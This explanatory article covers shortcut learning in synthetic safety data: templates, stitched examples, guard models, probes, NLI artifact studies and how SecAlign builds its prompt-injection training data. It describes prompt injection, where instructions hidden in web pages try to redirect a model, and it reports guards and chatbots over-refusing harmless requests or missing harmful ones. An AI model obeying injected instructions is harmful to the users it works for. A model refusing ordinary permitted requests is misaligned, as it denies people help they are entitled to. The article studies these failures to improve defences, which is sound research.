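# Shortcut learning from construction artifacts in synthetic safety training data

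## How synthetic safety data is made and what a shortcut is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn which requests to refuse from examples of harmful and harmless requests. Developers need thousands of these examples and make most of them rather than collecting them from real users. They have other models write them, fill in templates, or combine existing texts. Examples made this way are called *synthetic safety data*.

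Every way of building a dataset leaves patterns in it that have nothing to do with harm, called *construction artifacts*. For example, the harmful requests may all be longer than the harmless ones, or all start with the same three words. If length and harm always go together in the training examples, the model can't distinguish the two from those examples and may learn to sort requests by length. This is called *shortcut learning*, and it becomes a problem when the model is used on real requests, where length and harm do not go together.

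### What the data trains

The most familiar use of this data is to teach a chatbot *refusal*, which means declining a request. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer takes a model that can already write and trains it further to reproduce a given response to each prompt, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. *Preference optimisation* often follows, commonly in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each prompt is paired with two responses, and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran both stages in that order on prompts from MSafeTemp, their multilingual corpus. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes more varied sources for the open model K2. Six annotators wrote about 1,200 seed prompts by hand, and the developers added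 public datasets.

A *guard model* is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so that an application can block what the guard flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one guard model to check the chatbot's inputs and another to check its outputs.

A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information activations hold, and only later used them as safety monitors. Probes take almost no compute to run. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that a probe needs tens to hundreds of labelled examples, and describes the training data as "almost always synthetic".

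### Why developers manufacture it

Real harmful material is scarce, at least in the variety that training needs, and *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason for using synthetic text. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had trouble finding long documents that were harmful throughout, and attributed it to internet regulation and censorship. Hiring native speakers to write dangerous prompts in dozens of languages is also slow and expensive, as Neuwinger and colleagues point out.

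Privacy is also a concern because real conversations contain personal information. Sharma and colleagues kept the company's user traffic out of their pool of harmless examples and had outside contractors supply the material instead.

Finally, synthetic data gives developers more control. They know how to label a request they generated to be harmful, and they can generate a new batch when a new threat appears. But these labels are not always reliable. In MSafeTemp, every variant inherits its harm label from the English prompt it was derived from. Safety experts who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones.

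*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets from before mid-December 2024, gives some idea of how common each method is. About half of the datasets were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them, and 26 were made from templates. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 onwards, 21 were written entirely by language models. More than half of the 2024 datasets took some or all of their entries from older ones. Very few datasets contain natural conversations with a chatbot. These shares are only a rough guide to training data, because 112 of the 144 datasets are for testing models.

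### Four methods and the traces they leave

A *template* is a fixed text frame with slots. HolisticBias, one of the datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review, uses 26 sentence frames and around 600 descriptive terms to make some 460,000 test cases. MSafeTemp starts from real harmful prompts. A language model replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with a named slot, such as "illicit substance". A second model checks the frame, the first one translates it, and then new terms go into the slots, some harmful and some not. The harmful words are removed before translation because many models refuse to translate or paraphrase a harmful request but will work on a frame without those words. The method turned 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

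Templates leave stock wording in the data. If a frame appears only around harmful terms, its words predict the label as well as the terms do. Neuwinger and colleagues guard against this by filling their frames with both harmful and harmless terms, which produces *minimal pairs*, inputs that differ in only one feature.

A developer can also ask a model to write whole requests instead of filling slots. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. A model without refusal training wrote queries for each category and then responses to them, and further steps translated and paraphrased the results. Such text can often be recognized by its style and length. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model trained on similar data, says that generated prompts look "too clean", with uniform grammar and everything spelled out, and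 that they run longer than the developer asked for. If the harmful examples are generated this way and the harmless ones are requests that people typed in a hurry, tidy writing becomes correlated with harm.

*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, describes synthetic prompts deliberately written as commands to match the inputs a guard receives in use. This choice is sensible, but because most of the other training text consists of statements, it also makes the command form a possible cue.

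A third method is to take harmful requests from one source and harmless ones from another. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained a guard on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic Red Team, a collection of people's attempts to provoke a chatbot, and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. Each prompt's source therefore determined its label. The test set took its harmful prompts from three other collections, but its harmless ones came from a held-out part of AlpacaEval. A guard that accepted whatever resembled AlpacaEval and rejected everything else could do well in both training and testing. Larger mixtures can have the same fault in some of their categories. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) merges more than 55 public datasets, and its groups for toxicity, privacy and jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training) contain only harmful prompts.

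*Stitched examples* join texts from different sources. Huang and colleagues built the LongSafety training set this way, with 17,000 examples that average about 40,900 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For some tasks, they took a misleading question and retrieved documents to accompany it. For others, they inserted harmful text into a harmless document. Stitching can leave traces in the position of the request, the *filler* (text with no bearing on the label), the visible join between the two, and the length of the example. Developers also use stitching to make data that trains models to resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in material such as a web page, hoping the model will obey it as if it came from the user.

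### One request, followed through

Suppose a developer is building data for a guard model that reads long documents, and wants a harmless example about getting candle wax out of a tablecloth. The developer puts this task into the template for the harmless half of the data, "Could you please explain how to [household task]?" A script then adds the finished sentence to the end of three encyclopaedia articles about gardening, on a new line after the word "Question:".

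The harmful half takes a different route. Its requests come from an old collection in which people typed orders, and another script drops each one between two paragraphs of a long news report, with no heading. By now a good deal besides the subject goes with the label:

| Cue | Harmless half | Harmful half | Bears on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request is for | Household tasks | Crimes | Yes |
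| Opening words | "Could you please explain" | "Write me a guide" | No |
| Sentence form | Polite question | Order | No |
| Spelling | Perfect | Slang and typing errors | No |
| Format | New line after "Question:" | No heading | No |
| Position | End | Middle | No |
| Filler | Gardening articles | News reports | No |
| Length | About 3,000 words | About 5,000 words | No |

A *cue* is any feature of an input that a model could use to classify it, whether or not the feature is related to harm. All eight rows are cues, and any one of them is enough to classify every input in this dataset correctly. For example, a guard that only looked for the word "Question:" would make no errors.

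### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of shortcut learning, classifying decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests but fails when the conditions change, whereas the intended solution still works.

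Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. It could also have sorted the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to tell which one the researchers intended.

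Another of their cases is closer to safety data. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. The training set was in effect an accidental paired-source dataset.

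In safety data, a *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue, works on the training data, and fails where the cue no longer predicts the label. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write a prompt as X = (C, S), where C is the intent, which determines whether the request is harmful, and S is the set of superficial features that happen to accompany refusals in the training data. They divide S into formatting (the markers that a chat system puts around the user's words) and vocabulary (words like "exploit"). They suspect that models learn to rely on S first because it is simpler.

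### In the data, detectable, decisive

Three claims about shortcuts need separate evidence: that the data contains an artifact, that a model can detect it, and that the model bases its decisions on it. Discussions of shortcuts often conflate these claims.

Simple counts can show that a dataset contains an artifact. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guards, all labeled "unharmful". A simple classifier can also reveal an artifact. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and got over 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same two datasets. A statistical model that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%. Surface wording was nearly enough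 to separate harmful from harmless requests, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show what they were using to tell them apart.

A model can often detect an artifact, but this doesn't show that its decisions depend on it. For example, any competent language model can tell a question from an order, but that doesn't mean it refuses orders. Feng and colleagues tested one guard model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which labels whether a response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses changed the refusal label in 9.9% of trials and the harm label in 3.1%, and the two labels mostly did not change together.

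To show that a model relies on a cue, someone has to change only the cue. The same researchers added "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses and changed nothing else. WildGuard, a guard trained on the dataset with the 10,651 refusals, switched its verdict to unharmful on 37.7% of the harmful test responses. Three control sentences, including one about Paris being the capital of France, together switched 0.7%. This is good evidence that WildGuard uses the apology as a cue. Showing that the habit comes from the training data also requires changing the data and retraining, as *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did for a chatbot that had started denying true facts about inventors.

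A model trained on data with an artifact does not always learn a shortcut. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations, and they still averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on real-world datasets not used in training. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) The probes therefore cannot have depended very heavily on any artifacts in the synthetic conversations.

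### Over-refusal and missed harm

A guard that relies on position will flag the candle-wax request if it is moved into the middle of a news report. For a guard or a probe, this mistake is a false positive; when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, it is called *over-refusal*. An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger because its developers had translated only the harmful half of their data. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. Murray and colleagues got a chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to refuse a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, though without the training data they could not say for certain which feature caused the refusal.

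*Missed harm* is the opposite mistake. The same guard lets a harmful request through when it comes at the end of the gardening articles, after "Question:". One of Wang and colleagues' probes scored 99.4% on data like its training set but flagged none of the requests in HarmBench, all of which are harmful. For chatbots, the usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful or injected requests that a model carries out.

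Compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones need to be measured together. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the open model GPT-OSS-20B carried out fewer than 1% of plain harmful requests, a very good score, but it refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests in the same frames. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the experts disputed many of the harmless labels. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut, because a developer can train a model to be cautious.

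## Why training settles on an artifact

Researchers found shortcuts in language datasets well before developers produced safety data in bulk. The best-studied case is *natural language inference* (NLI). In this task, a model reads a *premise*, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a *hypothesis*, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch". It then decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis certainly true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or certainly false (contradiction), which it can't properly do from the hypothesis alone.

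### Classifiers that saw half of each example

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that only counts words and word pairs, and gave it the hypotheses without the premises. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, a dataset of roughly 550,000 examples, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

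The giveaways came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the data. They saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones. The example in their instructions described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Length was also a clue to the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

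In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets built in different ways.

| Dataset | How its makers got the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | People wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Software filled templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
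| FN+ | Software swapped words | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Software replaced pronouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SciTail | Converted from quiz answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Software generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules edited existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The classifier beat guessing on six of the ten datasets, and on SPR it beat the best published result of 80.6%. Automatic editing can leave a trace, as it did in FN+, where software made false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that meant something else. This sometimes broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". But Poliak and colleagues found no clear relation between how a dataset was built and how large its leak was, and their classifier found no leak in DPR, which was also made by software.

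Having a language model write the data doesn't solve this problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on hypotheses from three language models and finds giveaways in all of them. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on human ones, so the models may share writing patterns. If they do, a developer who trains on one model's text and tests on another's could miss the artifact.

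### From a leak to a habit

These results show that the data contained the cues. Gururangan and colleagues also argued that full NLI models, which read both sentences, depended heavily on them. They split the test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of their three models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the models relied on the cues, but examples that a word-counting classifier gets wrong may simply be harder.

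*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests this more directly by taking examples with a giveaway in the hypothesis and rewriting the premise so that the correct label changes. Models trained on both sentences were able to follow the new premise despite the giveaway. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more tasks and datasets, where results varied and some models did rely on half the input. A classifier's failure on half the input doesn't prove that the data is clean, because *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some easy patterns only appear when a classifier sees both halves.

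In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models treat a premise as entailing any hypothesis built from its words, and found that models clearly behaved as if they had learned this shortcut. Such a model would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. Even among those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

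Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each rule, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. All four did well on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, the models were nearly always right where the rule worked, but their accuracy was mostly under 10% where it failed, while random guessing would give 50%.

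BERT got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. But it had done well on earlier grammar tests that require telling a subject from an object, so it probably had the information it needed and didn't use it.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, manipulated the training data from SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers lie in an accompanying passage. In 28,263 of the 87,599 training examples, the answer is in the passage's first sentence. They trained one copy of BERT on only those examples and another on a random sample of the same size. They then measured F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The copy trained on the random sample scored 85.06. The copy trained on first-sentence answers scored 37.48 overall, with 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was elsewhere.

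Ko and colleagues then shuffled the sentences of the training passages so that the same answers appeared in different places, and the score recovered to 81.90. This is strong evidence that the fixed position had caused the failure. The comparison with safety data isn't exact, because these models answer by predicting the start and end positions of a stretch of text, which makes a positional shortcut easier to learn than it is for a chatbot that writes its answer.

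### Is every correlation suspect?

Some researchers tried to define which cues count as artifacts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed the strictest definition, which counts any single feature that predicts the label. The paper argues that understanding language means combining many pieces of a text, so no single piece should settle the answer. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, for example, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. A task is a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, makes one label more likely than another. With two labels, p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i. A model that exploits any departure from this has learned something about how people wrote the data, not how words combine into meaning.

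They also explain why departures from an even split are so hard to avoid. Suppose a feature occurs equally often with both labels, but the person collecting examples has a slight aversion to seeing it with label 0, and so discards each such example with probability r and draws another. For every example of the feature with label 1, an average of 1 − r examples with label 0 remain, so the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, the share is about 56%.

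Collecting more data the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50%, but it does make the bias easier to detect. The usual test statistic is z = (p − 0.5)/(0.5/√n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of examples containing the feature. At 56%, z is about 1.2 with 100 examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 examples, z is about 12, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

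Gardner and colleagues applied the test to the 28,000 words in SNLI and found a very large number of biased ones, including "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label. To see whether this affected a model's predictions, they fed it single words with the other sentence left blank. A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly correlated with that label than when it was weakly correlated. This shows that the words influence the model, but not how often they determine its answer on normal inputs, which are longer than one word.

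The definition wrongly treats very different correlations alike. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the review "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "film" usually doesn't change the verdict, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only "pizza" is an artifact in the relevant sense, because the label doesn't depend on it and the correlation could vanish among people who dislike pizza.

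Counting can't reveal this difference. Eisenstein constructs a case in which negated and plain sentences are balanced so that neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the verdict on its own, although changing either would flip it. A correlation is therefore a reason to look at a feature, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether the feature is an artifact. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a related distinction between features that have no bearing on the label and features that affect the label but don't determine it alone. A model should ignore the first kind, but training it to ignore the second would be a mistake.

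In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object to balancing the data until no word predicts the label, which is the remedy the definition suggests. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove what the model needs to learn how "not" works, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They add that some correlations are useful defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should assume so until the text indicates otherwise.

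Eisenstein's test is more useful for safety data. Moving a request from the middle of a document to the end doesn't make it more or less harmful, so a correlation between position and harm is an artifact. The word "explosive" is a harder case. It doesn't by itself show that a request is harmful, since people also write about explosive growth, but replacing it can make a dangerous request harmless.

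### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a guard model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, each a long text containing one request. All the labels are correct, but the request comes last in 95% of the harmful examples and only 10% of the harmless ones. A rule that flags any text in which the request comes last, regardless of what the request is, would correctly classify 950 harmful examples and 900 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%.

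*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Of the 1,050 texts with the request last, 950 are harmful, which leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty. Of the other 950 texts, only 50 are harmful, which leaves 0.30 bits. The weighted average is 0.38 bits, so the mutual information between the request's position and the label is about 0.62 bits.

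The developer now deploys the guard. It receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Users put the request last 90% of the time, regardless of what they are asking for.

| | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 100 of 1,000 | 8,910 of 9,900 |
| Correct decisions | 92.5% | 10.8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 90.5% | 1% |
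| Information in position | 0.62 bits | 0 bits |

The rule still catches 90% of the harmful requests, so it would look effective in a test on harmful requests alone. But it also flags 90% of everything else, so a flag is no longer evidence of harm. A held-out test set made by the same script would not reveal the problem, since the rule would score about 92.5% there too.

### How much a cue reveals

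It is tempting to explain the shortcut by the amount of information in the cue. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, do this for models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They write φ(x) for a surface feature of a prompt x, such as its position, and z for its label, and give this condition for a shortcut:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(semantic intent(x); z)

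The surface feature carries much more information about the label than the intent does, so training can reduce error by relying on that feature.

The worked example doesn't meet this condition, and no correctly labelled dataset can. If the labels follow intent, anyone who knows the intent knows the label, so intent carries the label's full 1 bit of information, and no feature can carry more. Position carries 0.62 bits in the example. Even if every harmful request came last and no harmless one did, position would only match intent at 1 bit.

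The condition can hold if many labels are wrong. Suppose the recorded labels contradict the real intent in 7.5% of cases, spread evenly over both classes, while position still predicts the recorded labels as well as before. Intent then carries about 0.62 bits of information about the recorded label, the same as position. If 25% of labels are wrong, intent carries only 0.19 bits, far less than position. Error rates like that do occur. The safety experts who checked MSafeTemp disputed about a third of the harmless labels in their sample.

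A model can learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct. In Ko and colleagues' training data, the answers were as good in the first-sentence set as in the random sample, yet BERT still learned the position. Li and colleagues' experiments do show defended models rejecting harmless text because of its position, so the effect is real even though their explanation is flawed. Intent is enough to predict the label, so a model's failure to use it must come from how easily training picks up each feature.

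### Simple features first

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and sometimes in place of them, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Either half was enough to classify nearly every training example, and the photographs alone could support 95.4% accuracy. The networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and swapping the photographs between images did not change their answers.

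In an artificial version with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, the network again used only the simple one. When the experimenters scrambled that feature, performance fell to chance, although the other 249 still predicted the correct class. Because every feature was equally informative, differences in information can't explain this result. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for small networks. If a straight-line boundary separates the classes, the network depends mainly on the one direction that separates them, however many other features are available.

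In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression and offer an account of when a network will move from a simple rule to a more complex one. Suppose you want to send the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a rule and then correct its errors. A more complex rule takes longer to describe but needs fewer corrections, and the best rule is the one that gives the shortest total message. In their experiments, networks switched features in the same order as ideal compressors.

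In the worked example, the position rule leaves 0.38 bits of uncertainty per training example, or about 760 bits over 2,000 examples, while intent leaves none. By this account, training should settle on intent only if a rule for recognising it takes fewer than 760 bits more to describe than "is the request last?". This margin shrinks to 76 bits with 200 examples and grows to about 7,600 with 20,000. More data of the same kind therefore helps because it adds exceptions that the position rule gets wrong, even though the correlation stays just as strong. If the script had put every harmful request last and no harmless one, there would be no exceptions, and the margin would be zero for any amount of data.

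That last case, like Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons, is an example of *underspecification*, where several rules fit the training data equally well. The 95% version is underspecified too. Intent is the only cue that classifies all 2,000 examples correctly by itself, but a large network could also use position and memorise the 150 exceptions, or supplement position with other cues, as a model could do with the negated sentences in MultiNLI. All of these solutions reach zero training error, but they behave very differently on new requests.

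### Which feature wins in a language model

Most of this work concerns networks trained from scratch or models far smaller than a current chatbot. A language model trained on much of the internet has already learned something about harm, so it may need little further training to recognise intent, though other cues may be even easier to learn.

One experiment tested 37 features of text to measure which ones a model relies on when two features predict the label equally well. For example, the experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to separate computer code in Spanish from prose in English, so either language or content was enough to tell the classes apart. They then gave it Spanish prose and English code, where the two features conflict, and the model sorted the passages by language.

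They ran the same test on 663 pairs of features, such as confident against hesitant wording or harmful against harmless advice, and trained on each pair in both possible combinations. They then gave each feature a single *strength* rating, like a chess rating. The difference between two ratings predicts how decisively the model follows one feature over the other. For pairs not used to calculate the ratings, they correctly predicted which feature would prevail 92.4% of the time after fine-tuning and 96.5% of the time for probes.

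Features that mark a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while harmfulness, lying and flattery were among the weakest. So if harm correlates with language in the training data, this model would probably learn to detect the language rather than the harm. An early version of HaloGuard treated non-Latin script as a sign of danger, which is what one would expect from this ranking.

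In a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness competed noticeably better with other features after fine-tuning, but the improvement was smaller for probes. When the prompt named the feature to sort by, fine-tuning usually shifted towards it, while probes that averaged activations over the passage barely changed. For those probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifted the average activations, which a prompt doesn't change much. A larger model and a clearer prompt therefore help less when developers train a probe, rather than fine-tune, on stitched or templated data where a strong cue happens to correlate with the label.

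The experiment was informal, and an AI system did much of the coding. The experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong. All the passages were synthetic, and most of the contests used perfect correlations, which are rare in real data. The ranking of harmfulness also depends on the kind of harm they chose, since an open request for a weapon might stand out more than bad advice in an ordinary passage.

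### Strength of the correlation and method of training

In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) inserted a single date into training texts of one class and fine-tuned models with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. When every training text in that class contained a date, adding one to all 25,000 test texts made the model assign 24,686 of them to that class. A model fine-tuned on clean data split them 14,003 to 10,997. The results are more mixed with weaker correlations.

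Models differ in how much accuracy they lose on clean text, where the shortcut is missing. In a setting with heavier insertions, a model with 22 million parameters classified film reviews up to 20 points better with the helpful inserted words than without them. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the difference was under one point, so the larger model could do the task without the cue. It may still have used the cue when it was present, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve.

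*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 20,000 invented people. The researchers controlled how strongly surnames predicted facts such as birthplace, and trained models to answer "I don't know" about people they had never encountered. The better the surname predicted the fact, the less often the models gave that answer. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

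The training method might also matter. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. For each of nine tasks, they planted a cue in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and used each method to train Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, 162 models in all. The table gives average accuracy on six of the tasks, with the 10% figure first.

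| Task and planted cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: answer is late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: correct response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Documents: correct response has a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: correct response has a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
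| Arithmetic: correct response has a keyword | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: correct answer is 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

Planting more of the cue substantially lowered scores in only two rows, and SFT lost the most in both. In one of them, a position cue, SFT lost 12 points and DPO lost less than one, though SFT still scored higher than DPO. The keywords and dates had almost no effect under any method, perhaps because a common word in the response doesn't stop a model from getting the content right.

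DPO may appear to resist position cues only because it changed the models less than SFT did. The SFT runs made three passes over the data at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate. At the 10% level, DPO's accuracy on the document tasks was between 30.5% and 31.1% whichever cue was present, as expected if it had barely changed the models. The feature-strength experiment also compared SFT and DPO, and on pairs with a clear winner both methods settled on the same feature.

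## Where the request or injected instruction sits

Shuieh and colleagues planted their position cue on purpose, and models trained with DPO seemed resistant to it. The training data for SecAlign, a method for training models to resist prompt injection, contained a position cue by accident, and models trained on it with DPO learned the cue.

An application that summarises web pages sends the model its own instruction and the page as one stream of text. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models to answer the application's instruction and ignore any hidden in the page.

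### How SecAlign builds its training data

The method starts with Cleaned Alpaca, an ordinary dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Many of its entries have three parts: an instruction, some data to apply it to, and a good response. A script turns each of these entries into a training example:

1. Take an entry, such as the instruction "Given a dish name, provide a recipe" with the data "Omelette".
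2. Pick another entry at random, such as "What are the origins of yoga?", and add its instruction to the end of the first entry's data. The data is now "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?"
3. Store the recipe as the preferred response and the answer about yoga as the rejected one.

Formatting markers show the model where the instruction ends and the data begins. In 10% of the examples, the script also inserts a fake answer to the original instruction, so the original task looks finished before the new one starts. Nobody has to write attacks or judge responses, because the dataset already contains both responses.

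DPO then trains the model on these examples. For an input x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is the same probability before training, β is a constant (0.1 in SecAlign), and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the recipe gains probability relative to the answer about yoga, regardless of why the recipe is the better response.

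The developers prefer the recipe because the yoga question is in the data. But the yoga question also comes at the end of the input, after another instruction, as does the injected instruction in every other training example. A model that obeyed the first instruction and ignored the last would get as low a loss as one that ignored instructions in the data. The script also skips entries without data, so every example contains an instruction to ignore, and the model gets no practice with inputs in which it should obey every instruction.

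The original helpfulness tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because each of the 805 prompts contained only one instruction, so the model had no later instruction to ignore. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did as well on these tests after the training as before. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how their models would handle several legitimate instructions, and suggested varying the position of the injections in training.

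In testing, the SecAlign paper varied where the injected instruction sat in the data, using SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 prompts. Without SecAlign, injections succeeded 54.7% of the time at the start of the data, 39.5% in the middle and 64.0% at the end. With it, the rates were 11.0%, 3.6% and 6.5%. The defence therefore cut the success rate by about 80% at the start, the position furthest from the one used in training, and by about 90% elsewhere. This doesn't show that the model had learned to ignore instructions in the data, because the injected instruction always came after the legitimate one.

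### Moving half of the injections

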